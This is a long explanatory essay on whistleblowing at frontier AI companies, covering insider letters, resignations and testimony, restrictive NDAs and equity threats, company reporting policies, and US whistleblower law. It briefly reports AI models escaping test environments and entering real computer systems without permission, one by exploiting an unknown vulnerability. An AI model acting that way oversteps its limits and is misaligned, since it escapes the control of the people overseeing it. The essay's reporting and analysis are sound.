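# Whistleblowing from frontier AI companies: the obstacles, the costs, and whether knowing a journalist beforehand helps

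## What counts as whistleblowing from an AI company

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or serious danger to someone who may be able to act on it. The United States has specific whistleblowing laws for workers in aviation, mining and nuclear power. In artificial intelligence, the insiders who matter most are at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. An insider has access to information the company has not published, and may be a current or former employee, a contractor, or an outside evaluator allowed to test a model.

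Since 2024, insiders at frontier AI companies have given warnings in open letters, resignation posts and testimony to lawmakers. Contracts restrict what they may say, the law protects only part of what they might report, and those who speak up can lose their jobs, shares and friends. One suggested remedy is prior contact, in which an insider gets to know a journalist before having anything to disclose. Whether that would help depends partly on what insiders have to disclose, much of which does not look like whistleblowing in the usual sense.

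### Three kinds of recipient

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an insider can raise a concern. An internal report goes to a manager, a hotline or the board. An external report goes to a regulator, the police or a legislature. A public disclosure goes to the press or into a public post on social media.

Wilson and colleagues, who write for groups that campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, define public disclosure more broadly, as telling anyone outside the company and the relevant public bodies. By that definition, an insider who confides in a spouse has made a public disclosure, so the narrower definition is more useful.

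What a disclosure can do depends on who receives it. An internal report lets the company fix the problem early and without embarrassment, but it achieves nothing if the manager who receives it is causing the problem. A government agency can receive technical secrets without competing against the company that owns them. A public disclosure reaches everyone, including competitors, and nobody can take it back.

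### Leaks, warnings and resignations

Leaking means releasing confidential information without permission, for any reason. Some leaks are whistleblowing, but an employee who passes a launch date to a reporter for fun, or sells a training method to a rival, exposes no wrongdoing or danger.

Motive is a poor test for separating the two, though some cases are obvious, because a resentful employee can report a real hazard. The conditions that Wilson and colleagues list for legal protection in US states concern what the disclosure is about and whether the person had reasonable cause to believe it, not how the person feels about their employer.

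Executives fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing and that their companies will become unmanageable, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The worry is fair, because the same document can easily contain both a recipe for training a model and a finding that the model is dangerous. Wilson and colleagues answer that the two can often be separated, since a company's method of safety testing may be a trade secret even when the result of the test is not.

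Warnings about lawful activities are harder to classify than reports of rule-breaking, such as a factory illegally dumping chemicals. An engineer who says that a company is legally building something that could kill people alleges a danger. The definition above covers that too, but it still requires a disclosure. If any reader of published papers could have formed the same opinion, the engineer is contributing to a debate, and working at the company does not make the opinion evidence.

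The same goes for resigning in public, a protest that may or may not reveal information. When Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders learned something about the company's priorities from this, but not about any particular event.

### Why insiders know first

Before any customer can use a frontier model, the company trains it, tests it and often uses it to work on the company's own code. Much of the risk arises in those stages, but outsiders can examine the model only once it is released, if it ever is. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI decided that month to hold back its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it doubted the model's safety, so the public could not test the model and had to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

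The danger in these early stages is real. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models of theirs had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told New York City lawmakers that OpenAI itself took days to find out. If so, insiders' knowledge has limits too, but they were still far ahead of everyone else.

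A New York Times report of 29 September 2026 better illustrates what only insiders can contribute. According to Lau and colleagues' summary, OpenAI employees had warned that oversight of model testing was weak, and executives dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule. The warnings are among the clearest cases of internal reporting in AI, because they concerned a particular practice, went to people who could change it, and could have come only from someone who knew how the testing worked.

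Governments are badly placed to make up the difference. Wilson and colleagues note that government agencies are short of qualified technical staff, the models are opaque, and Washington and Silicon Valley distrust each other. Companies do volunteer information, including the news of the summer's break-outs. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators embedded access to the company's systems, and OpenAI matched the promise. That would increase the number of insiders, but it would not oblige a company to publish what the evaluators find.

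### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. The companies, they wrote, had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

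Eleven of the thirteen signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign openly, and the four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

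It made four requests of the companies:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by withholding shares or other benefits that people have already earned.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture in which current and former staff may raise concerns with any of these, or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
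4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last request, the signatories conceded that insiders should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should go through an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public.

The press immediately called the letter whistleblowing, but some of the same outlets were disappointed by it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article, which was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and it had a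 hotline for anonymous concerns.

Platformer also gave the obvious explanation for the letter's thin charges, that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, because people with nothing to reveal could have written the same letter. The letter did disclose that signatories were gagged, but Vox had already reported on OpenAI's agreements the month before. The letter seems best described as a demand for the right to blow the whistle, made by people who mostly had not yet done so.

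### The staff letter of July 2026

Two years later, the number of signatories had grown from thirteen to a thousand. In *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, Washenko (2026) reported on 28 July that workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed a letter to the US government seeking a way to slow the development of AI.

The signatories were insiders and the recipient could act, so two parts of the definition fit. The third is doubtful, because a request for a policy is political speech, and its merits need not depend on any secret. The argument for counting it as whistleblowing is that outsiders cannot easily learn what the staff of these companies think, and a thousand signatures are hard to dismiss as the complaint of a few malcontents. But staff opinion is weak evidence of what a company has done, and a regulator who wanted to open an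 investigation would need someone to describe an event.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

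They contained mostly judgements and forecasts. Coxon thought that the companies were racing each other towards AI that improves itself, that such systems would soon be superhuman, and that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable. One claim, however, reported something he had heard on the inside. In a post reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* observed that nobody can independently verify this claim.

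As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out, he never said that the companies' safety work was fake, only that it was inadequate given the pressure of the race. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that it would have to. His account therefore differs from the usual report of wrongdoing, in which people say they saw it happen.

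Much of the rest was already public. The companies had announced the break-outs themselves, other safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings, and AI companies had talked about the threat to humanity for years, which sceptics saw as a kind of advertising.

The replies contained more new information than the posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to a plan for superintelligence. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. In the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) argues that this confirmation turned a resignation into a disclosure.

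I think the viral theory is half right. The replies confirmed that senior people believe in the danger, which was already fairly well known, but they did not show that these people had been hiding their fear from the press. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and The Next Web noted that many serious researchers put it far lower. The public learned more about Anthropic from his remark about the missing plan than from anything in Coxon's thread, and he made that remark without resigning.

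On 5 October 2026 Coxon testified voluntarily at a ten-hour hearing of the New York City Council, at the request of its Speaker, Julie Menin. By the definitions above, his September posts were addressed to the public and his testimony was an external report, since the Council is a legislature. He told the Council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. According to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, he also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

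The remark about code comes closest to a disclosure in the strict sense. It describes a working practice that outsiders cannot see, and it bears directly on whether humans still oversee the systems. But it is so general that an inspector following it up would first have to ask which code was involved, at which company, and what had gone wrong.

Two other former insiders testified remotely, both under subpoena. Kokotajlo's account of the late discovery at OpenAI was more specific than anything Coxon offered, but he had left the company by June 2024, so he cannot have witnessed the incident as an employee. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave a firsthand account. He had sent the head of the company, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures in an attempt to stop a deal with the Pentagon. Google signed the deal, he said, while senior policy staff were still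 reviewing his proposals. He had first told this story in an essay in July. Of the three accounts, Turner's looks most like conventional whistleblowing because it includes a date, a document and a decision.

Yet Coxon was the one the headlines called a whistleblower. Axios did so the day after he resigned, and so did the news agency AFP in *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026), published by Digital Journal. Menin used the word for all three witnesses. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes her statement that "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI."

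People probably call Coxon a whistleblower more because of his position than because of what he posted. He had worked at two of the companies he criticised, he spoke under his own name, and he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. That is enough to fit the everyday meaning of a whistleblower as someone who speaks against an employer and suffers for it. A lawyer deciding whether he had made a protected disclosure, meaning one the law forbids his employer to punish him for, would care much less about what he gave up.

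### Dangers that break no law

Older definitions of whistleblowing focused on misconduct. Wilson and colleagues write that California's general law typically protects disclosures of illegal acts, while New York's also covers disclosures of a serious and specific danger to public health or safety. Aviation workers are better protected than either state law would suggest, because federal law covers reports about air safety and detailed regulations provide a standard for judging whether a practice is unsafe.

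AI has had few such regulations. In June 2025, Wilson and colleagues found no law that specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. States have since passed laws, but in September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in Congress, and the accord that company leaders signed with President Trump that month relies on the industry to regulate itself. A company that ignored the accord might not violate any statute. Hilton and colleagues had already objected in 2024 that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

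New York's wording helps only insiders whose concerns are both serious and specific, such as a tester who reports that a model escaped its test environment on a particular day. Coxon's fear of a race between companies is very serious, but hard to call specific.

Wilson and colleagues propose protecting reports to the government on any of three grounds: illegality, significant risk to public welfare, or a breach of the company's own public commitments. The third gives insiders a written standard to cite where the law has none, but it leaves careful companies that make commitments more exposed than careless ones that don't. The public welfare ground would cover far more of what AI insiders fear. But companies would have to guess which fears entitle employees to disclose confidential material, and reasonable people inside the same laboratory disagree by orders of magnitude about how dangerous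 the work is.

Lawmakers still tend to use the older idea of whistleblowing as reporting violations of the law. One proposal before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a portion of the fines from AI companies that violate laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). Under such a rule, Coxon would receive nothing for his account of hurried companies and barely checked code unless someone could identify a law the companies had broken by hurrying.

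## What company agreements forbid and what company reporting policies promise

By the time insiders have something specific to report, they have usually signed contracts that limit whom they may tell. They sign some when they join and sometimes more when they leave, with money depending on whether they sign. The same companies have policies that invite staff to raise concerns internally and promise that they won't be punished for it. Companies can enforce the contracts, but it is much less clear that employees can hold them to these promises.

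### Four contract terms

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing confidential information, even if it is true and alarming, and normally outlasts the job. A former employee bound only by an NDA may still call the company reckless. A non-disparagement clause forbids such criticism, even if it is based entirely on published facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo turned down a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports insiders. But he wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak", because of confidentiality terms he had signed on joining. He could criticize OpenAI's priorities in public, but describing the internal documents behind his opinion might have broken those terms.

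Compulsory arbitration means that an employee agrees in advance to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration is often quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, which can suit both sides. But there is no jury, and usually no public record that would let other insiders find out how earlier cases ended.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a critical book about the company. Transformer reports that Meta then used the arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. When she appeared on stage in London in late 2025, she sealed her lips and pointed to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation came near Facebook. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that frontier AI companies can also neutralise laws meant to help whistleblowers through the agreements they require employees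 to sign.

The fourth term gives the company control over equity. Business Insider explains that technology workers often accept a lower salary in exchange for shares, which can make up most of their pay. Vested equity is the part they have already earned, so a company that cancels it is in effect taking back wages. A private company can also apply pressure without cancelling equity, by excluding someone from share sales. Its staff can generally sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so a person who is excluded can't turn their shares into cash.

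### Why companies want secrecy

Companies have good reasons for NDAs. A training method that took years to find may fit on a page, and a competitor who reads that page could use the method without doing the research. Descriptions of how a company guards its models would help anyone trying to steal them.

Some information is also dangerous to publish. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe one escape from a test environment in which an OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public had a strong interest in learning about the escape, but an employee who published the vulnerability before it was fixed would have helped attackers.

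Companies also keep secrets from their own staff. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz recalled that Anthropic's chief executive had described a need-to-know rule for key matters, and that a former OpenAI employee had often been unable to tell the person next to him what he was working on. This secrecy limits the damage one leaker can do, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice that something is wrong.

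None of this justifies banning criticism based on public facts. The best defence of a non-disparagement clause is that both sides in a dispute may want to end it, and one may accept money to keep quiet. That is reasonable when both have lawyers and each promises not to attack the other. It is much harder to defend a standard exit form that puts people's already earned pay at risk.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

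OpenAI used such a form. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after two years of work on governance and forecasting. According to an article in Vox by the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agreement he refused to sign would have banned him from ever criticizing OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

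Signing was also risky. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, points out that signatories became personally liable, without limit, for any financial or reputational harm they later caused. In principle, one critical blog post could cost them more than they owned. Signatories also could not mention the agreement, so they could not warn colleagues who were about to leave, and outsiders were unlikely to hear of it until somebody refused to sign.

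On 11 May Kokotajlo confirmed in an online comment that he had refused, and that he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Piper's article appeared on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, according to AIWI.

The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology, which *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

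Vox answered on 22 May with leaked papers, including incorporation documents from April 2023 with Altman's signature. It reported that senior leaders had approved the provisions on taking back equity. The signed documents show that the power to take back equity had been on paper, under Altman's name, for more than a year, though they don't prove that he had read or remembered the relevant clause. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

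OpenAI backed down on 23 May in a memo to former employees, quoted by NBC Los Angeles. The company wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, and apologised for not changing the language sooner. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most past employees from the clauses. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

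In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law. According to Transformer, the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such reports.

This was a more serious charge than the one in May. The main argument for NDAs, that they keep secrets from competitors, hardly applies to regulators. And an employee who has to ask the company for permission to report it reveals their identity, even if the company always says yes.

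Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any penalties for raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley followed in August, asking how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities. When AIWI wrote its account, nobody had made public whether the SEC had acted on the complaint.

### How much of a family's wealth was at stake

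Press estimates put Kokotajlo's equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. If that was 85% of his family's net worth, the family had only about $300,000 to $350,000 that OpenAI could not take away.

For other employees, the share of household wealth at risk is the value of their vested equity divided by the household's total wealth after debts, including that equity. If the equity is worth $2 million, a household with another $350,000 after debts stands to lose 85% of its wealth, one with another $1 million 67%, and one with another $5 million 29%. Researchers who have spent most of their short careers at one company will tend to be near the top of that range.

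Those figures use the value of the shares before tax. If tax took 40% on a sale, the same $2 million would be worth $1.2 million to the family, and for a household with $350,000 in other assets, the shares would fall to 77% of total assets.

OpenAI says nobody, including Kokotajlo, ever lost vested equity this way, but he could not have known that when he refused. If an employee saw only a 10% chance that the company would carry out its threat, the expected loss on $2 million would still be $200,000, more than half of what Kokotajlo's family had outside OpenAI. If the company did carry it out, the family would lose the full $2 million.

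An employee who took that risk got the right to say something later, but Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he was not sure what he would want to say. It is understandable that nearly everyone else seems to have signed.

### What changed after 2024

More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements, and AIWI counted only five who had said publicly that the company released them. The others may also have been released, since most people have no reason to announce it. But the post *OpenAI Fallout* noted when the news broke that anyone OpenAI hadn't released would still be barred by contract from saying so.

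Anthropic had a milder version of the problem, with non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. After public discussion of the terms, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. He added that people who had signed them were free to say so.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked the companies about their current policies in a questionnaire, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). In November 2025 OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but exempted reports made internally or to regulators, and that it used non-disparagement clauses only in specific mutual agreements. Google DeepMind also said its clauses limited only public disclosure. Anthropic said its agreements contained no clauses that could deter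 people from disclosing safety concerns.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored companies on whether they explicitly state that NDAs cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google received 7 each, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received zero.

Jacob Coxon's public criticism tested OpenAI's promise, and he kept his shares. But OpenAI could still break the promise. AIWI quotes the legal publication Lawfare, which observed that the law that allowed OpenAI to propose the NDAs didn't change when the company backed down, and that any other frontier AI company could propose similar ones.

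Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the pending federal bills would bar companies from requiring workers to agree to arbitration before any dispute exists. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also make restrictive NDAs unenforceable against the reports it covers. A July 2026 guide listed in AIWI's *Publications* asks lawmakers to go further and protect people whose pay is mostly equity.

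Britain has been arguing about NDAs for longer, mainly because employers used them to hide sexual harassment. The Employment Rights Act 2025 contains a provision to void agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. The Labour MP Louise Haigh brought Wynn-Williams's case into the argument in September 2025, telling the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach of an order Meta had obtained. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had voluntarily accepted those terms when she left in 2017 and had not had to pay anything so far. The new provision would do little to protect an AI researcher who warns that a model is dangerous, because the warning concerns neither harassment nor discrimination.

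### Who receives a report and who investigates it

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, a few months after the complaint to the SEC, and was the first frontier AI company to do so. In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, set out in its *AI Companies*, for the others to publish theirs. It asks companies to then publish results, such as how many reports they receive and how many of the people who made them have since left. AIWI argues that none of this would reveal a trade secret, which seems right. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, but he did not name the company.

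Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs when AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) appeared in late January, although Google's general code of conduct is public. In the table below, the entries for Google DeepMind and xAI rely on what the companies told the Future of Life Institute, and the entry for Anthropic combines its answers to the institute with the published part of its policy.

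| Company | Who receives a report | Who investigates | Anonymity | Promise against retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (policy of January 2026) | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or a hotline | An internal team for misconduct; Compliance and subject experts review safety concerns | Yes, and the company can write back | Retaliation forbidden, with discipline up to dismissal |
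| Anthropic (partial policy and answers, late 2025) | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | A function that can investigate senior management | Yes, through an outside reporting tool | Set penalties and a procedure for investigating retaliation |
| Google DeepMind (answers, November 2025) | The board, ethics or compliance officers, Legal, HR or an outside party | A function that can investigate senior management | Yes, with technical safeguards | Bans seven named forms, including blacklisting and lawsuits |
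| xAI (answers, November 2025) | Managers, Legal or HR | A function that can investigate senior management | Yes, but with no technical safeguards specified | Names no form of retaliation and no penalty |

The column on investigators makes the companies look better than it should, because it relies on their own descriptions, which outsiders cannot check where the policy is not public. All four companies, including OpenAI, chose the most favourable answer available, that their whistleblowing function can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Google DeepMind gave some of the most favourable answers about itself in the questionnaire, yet AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

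OpenAI's published *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. If an employee reports fraud, an internal team gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or a company rule. The investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome.

If an employee reports a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and may take the matter to senior leadership or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This process is meant to establish whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. The policy distinguishes it from a formal investigation.

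Competent people disagree about whether a model is safe, and a compliance officer can't settle the question. OpenAI executives, for example, reportedly dismissed some employees' warnings about model testing. A reviewer could conclude that the right executives had heard the warnings and made a decision, and close the case. The reporting process is therefore much more useful for raising problems executives haven't heard about than for challenging their decisions.

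Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for handling dangerous models. Other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not published. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. The officer is in charge of the safety rules and so understands reports about them, but those reports may also be about the officer's own work. Complaints about the officer's own behaviour go instead to the company's president, another co-founder.

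Anthropic committed to monitoring its reporting system and having it reviewed internally and externally, which AIWI called a first among frontier AI companies. Regularly publishing the results would let outsiders see whether people use the system and what happens afterwards to those who do.

### What a promise against retaliation is worth

OpenAI's policy forbids dismissing, demoting, harassing or isolating someone for raising a concern in good faith. It lets staff go to a government authority without telling the company first, which answers the central charge in the 2024 complaint. It does not give staff the same freedom to go to the press, and it lists media leaks as an example of misconduct.

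The definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Every company needs that exception, because without it a poor employee could prevent their own dismissal by filing a report. But a manager who wanted to punish someone for reporting would also call the punishment feedback or performance management.

Even if the company breaches its policy, the employee may have no grounds to sue. Most US technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI notes that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it says so explicitly and the employment contract does not remove that right. OpenAI's policy contains no such binding language. AIWI also found no way to appeal the outcome and no sign of regular reports to the board or the public about how the system is working.

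According to the same assessment, OpenAI has made real improvements. The company had fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, though it told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving them. Staff can now expect an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30. For some kinds of complaint, including retaliation, the company may check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case, but a manager could wait until after that to retaliate. The Future of Life Institute looked for at least twelve months of monitoring after an investigation, and in November 2025 it gave all eight companies zero.

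Some evidence suggests that internal reporting channels help. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer important lawsuits. The study doesn't show that the reports caused this, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

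According to AIWI, people who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented. This figure does not measure how likely an internal report is to lead to retaliation. One would expect a large majority anyway, because about three-quarters of the people who won SEC awards had also reported internally first, and a company can hardly punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator that it never hears about.

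Koch (October 2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI had exposed the risks of relying on the companies' own systems. OpenAI had by then published the most detailed reporting policy of any frontier AI company, so the dispute is mostly about what happens when someone uses it.

### Whether staff know about the channels and trust them

AIWI has surveyed insiders. Koch described the survey to The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, while it was still open. AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its network, publicly called for responses, and collected no names. It asked about people's ability to judge risks, their confidence in government, and their awareness of support organisations and internal policies.

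Around 55% of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have, or did not know where to find it. The vast majority had received no training on it. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and every respondent doubted that the government would understand or act on a concern.

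These percentages describe the people who answered and may not hold for everyone at the companies. People who respond to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the survey may overstate distrust. They have probably also thought more about whistleblowing, so those who did not respond may know even less. A small or like-minded group is also more likely to give a unanimous answer. The finding about awareness seems the most reliable, because it concerns what people know instead of what they fear, and because a company could easily refute it, if it were wrong, by surveying its own staff and publishing the result.

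The comments AIWI has released suggest why ignorance persists. One respondent felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected using the official channel to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Koch said that AIWI rephrases such quotations, so the wording may not be the respondents' own. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned which staff had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If so, even finding out how to report a problem could attract a manager's attention. At one company, which Koch would not name, staff were unsure whether they were allowed to go to the board.

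A follow-up survey, developed with Coventry University, may give firmer numbers. It is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to filter out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report. In the invitation, the organisers promise "no metadata collection" but explain further down that they monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. This may be harmless, but the people AIWI most wants to hear from are the ones who will read far enough to notice the discrepancy.

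## Which reports to managers and governments the law protects

Employees can rarely enforce a company's own promise not to retaliate in court, so they have to look for a statute that protects them. How much a whistleblower statute helps depends on whom it covers, what they may report, who may receive the report, and what they can recover if the employer punishes them anyway. An engineer who accurately reports a real danger to the right official may still have no claim if the only law that covers her protects only reports of fraud.

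### General American law

Whistleblower laws are exceptions to the rule that employers can dismiss people at will, but no general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and everyone else depends on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the general law most likely to apply to staff of frontier AI companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. It protects employees in every industry who report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, employees need "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a violation of law, so they can be mistaken about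 the law and still be protected. Employees who win their case can recover damages, and the employer may owe them a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that the section protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the problem. Executives often know about a problem before an employee complains, so a company might otherwise argue that the complaint disclosed nothing. One argument against that position, made in a filing with the court, was that the legislature had repeatedly strengthened the section, including by extending it to internal complaints.

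Section 1102.5 does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it also does not cover contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that frontier AI companies often rely on contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, is one of two federal laws that protect reports about financial wrongdoing. It covers employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Employees fired for such a report can get their jobs back, with back pay and compensation for other losses. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but a private company's own staff generally don't have this protection until the company lists its shares.

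Protection under Sarbanes-Oxley has often depended on who counts as an employee. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and another non-profit, reports that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints. In many of the dismissed cases, the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries' employees in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

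The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous, with double back pay for people who report securities violations. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court unanimously limited its protection against retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, said it had dismissed him after he reported suspected violations to senior management. Because he had not gone to the SEC, he was not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The ruling gives cautious employees a reason to tell the SEC before they tell their manager, although most companies want employees to report internally first.

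An AI insider can use these laws only if the danger also concerns investors. If a company tells shareholders that it tests every model thoroughly, a tester who knows that it skipped the tests can reasonably allege that it misled them. But a company that describes its risks honestly and takes them anyway has not deceived anyone.

A lesser-known federal law covers more. Since 2013, it has protected employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or misconduct in government contracts. Several frontier AI companies sell to the government, so their staff may qualify. The text contains no requirement that the danger come from the contracted work, but an employer would surely argue that it must, and it would be risky for an employee to rely on the wider reading.

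A similar law covers defence contractors. According to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would protect whistleblowers at these contractors even when a federal employee orders the reprisal. That would matter to someone whose warning about a military AI project led a Pentagon official, rather than the company, to want them punished.

### California's SB 53

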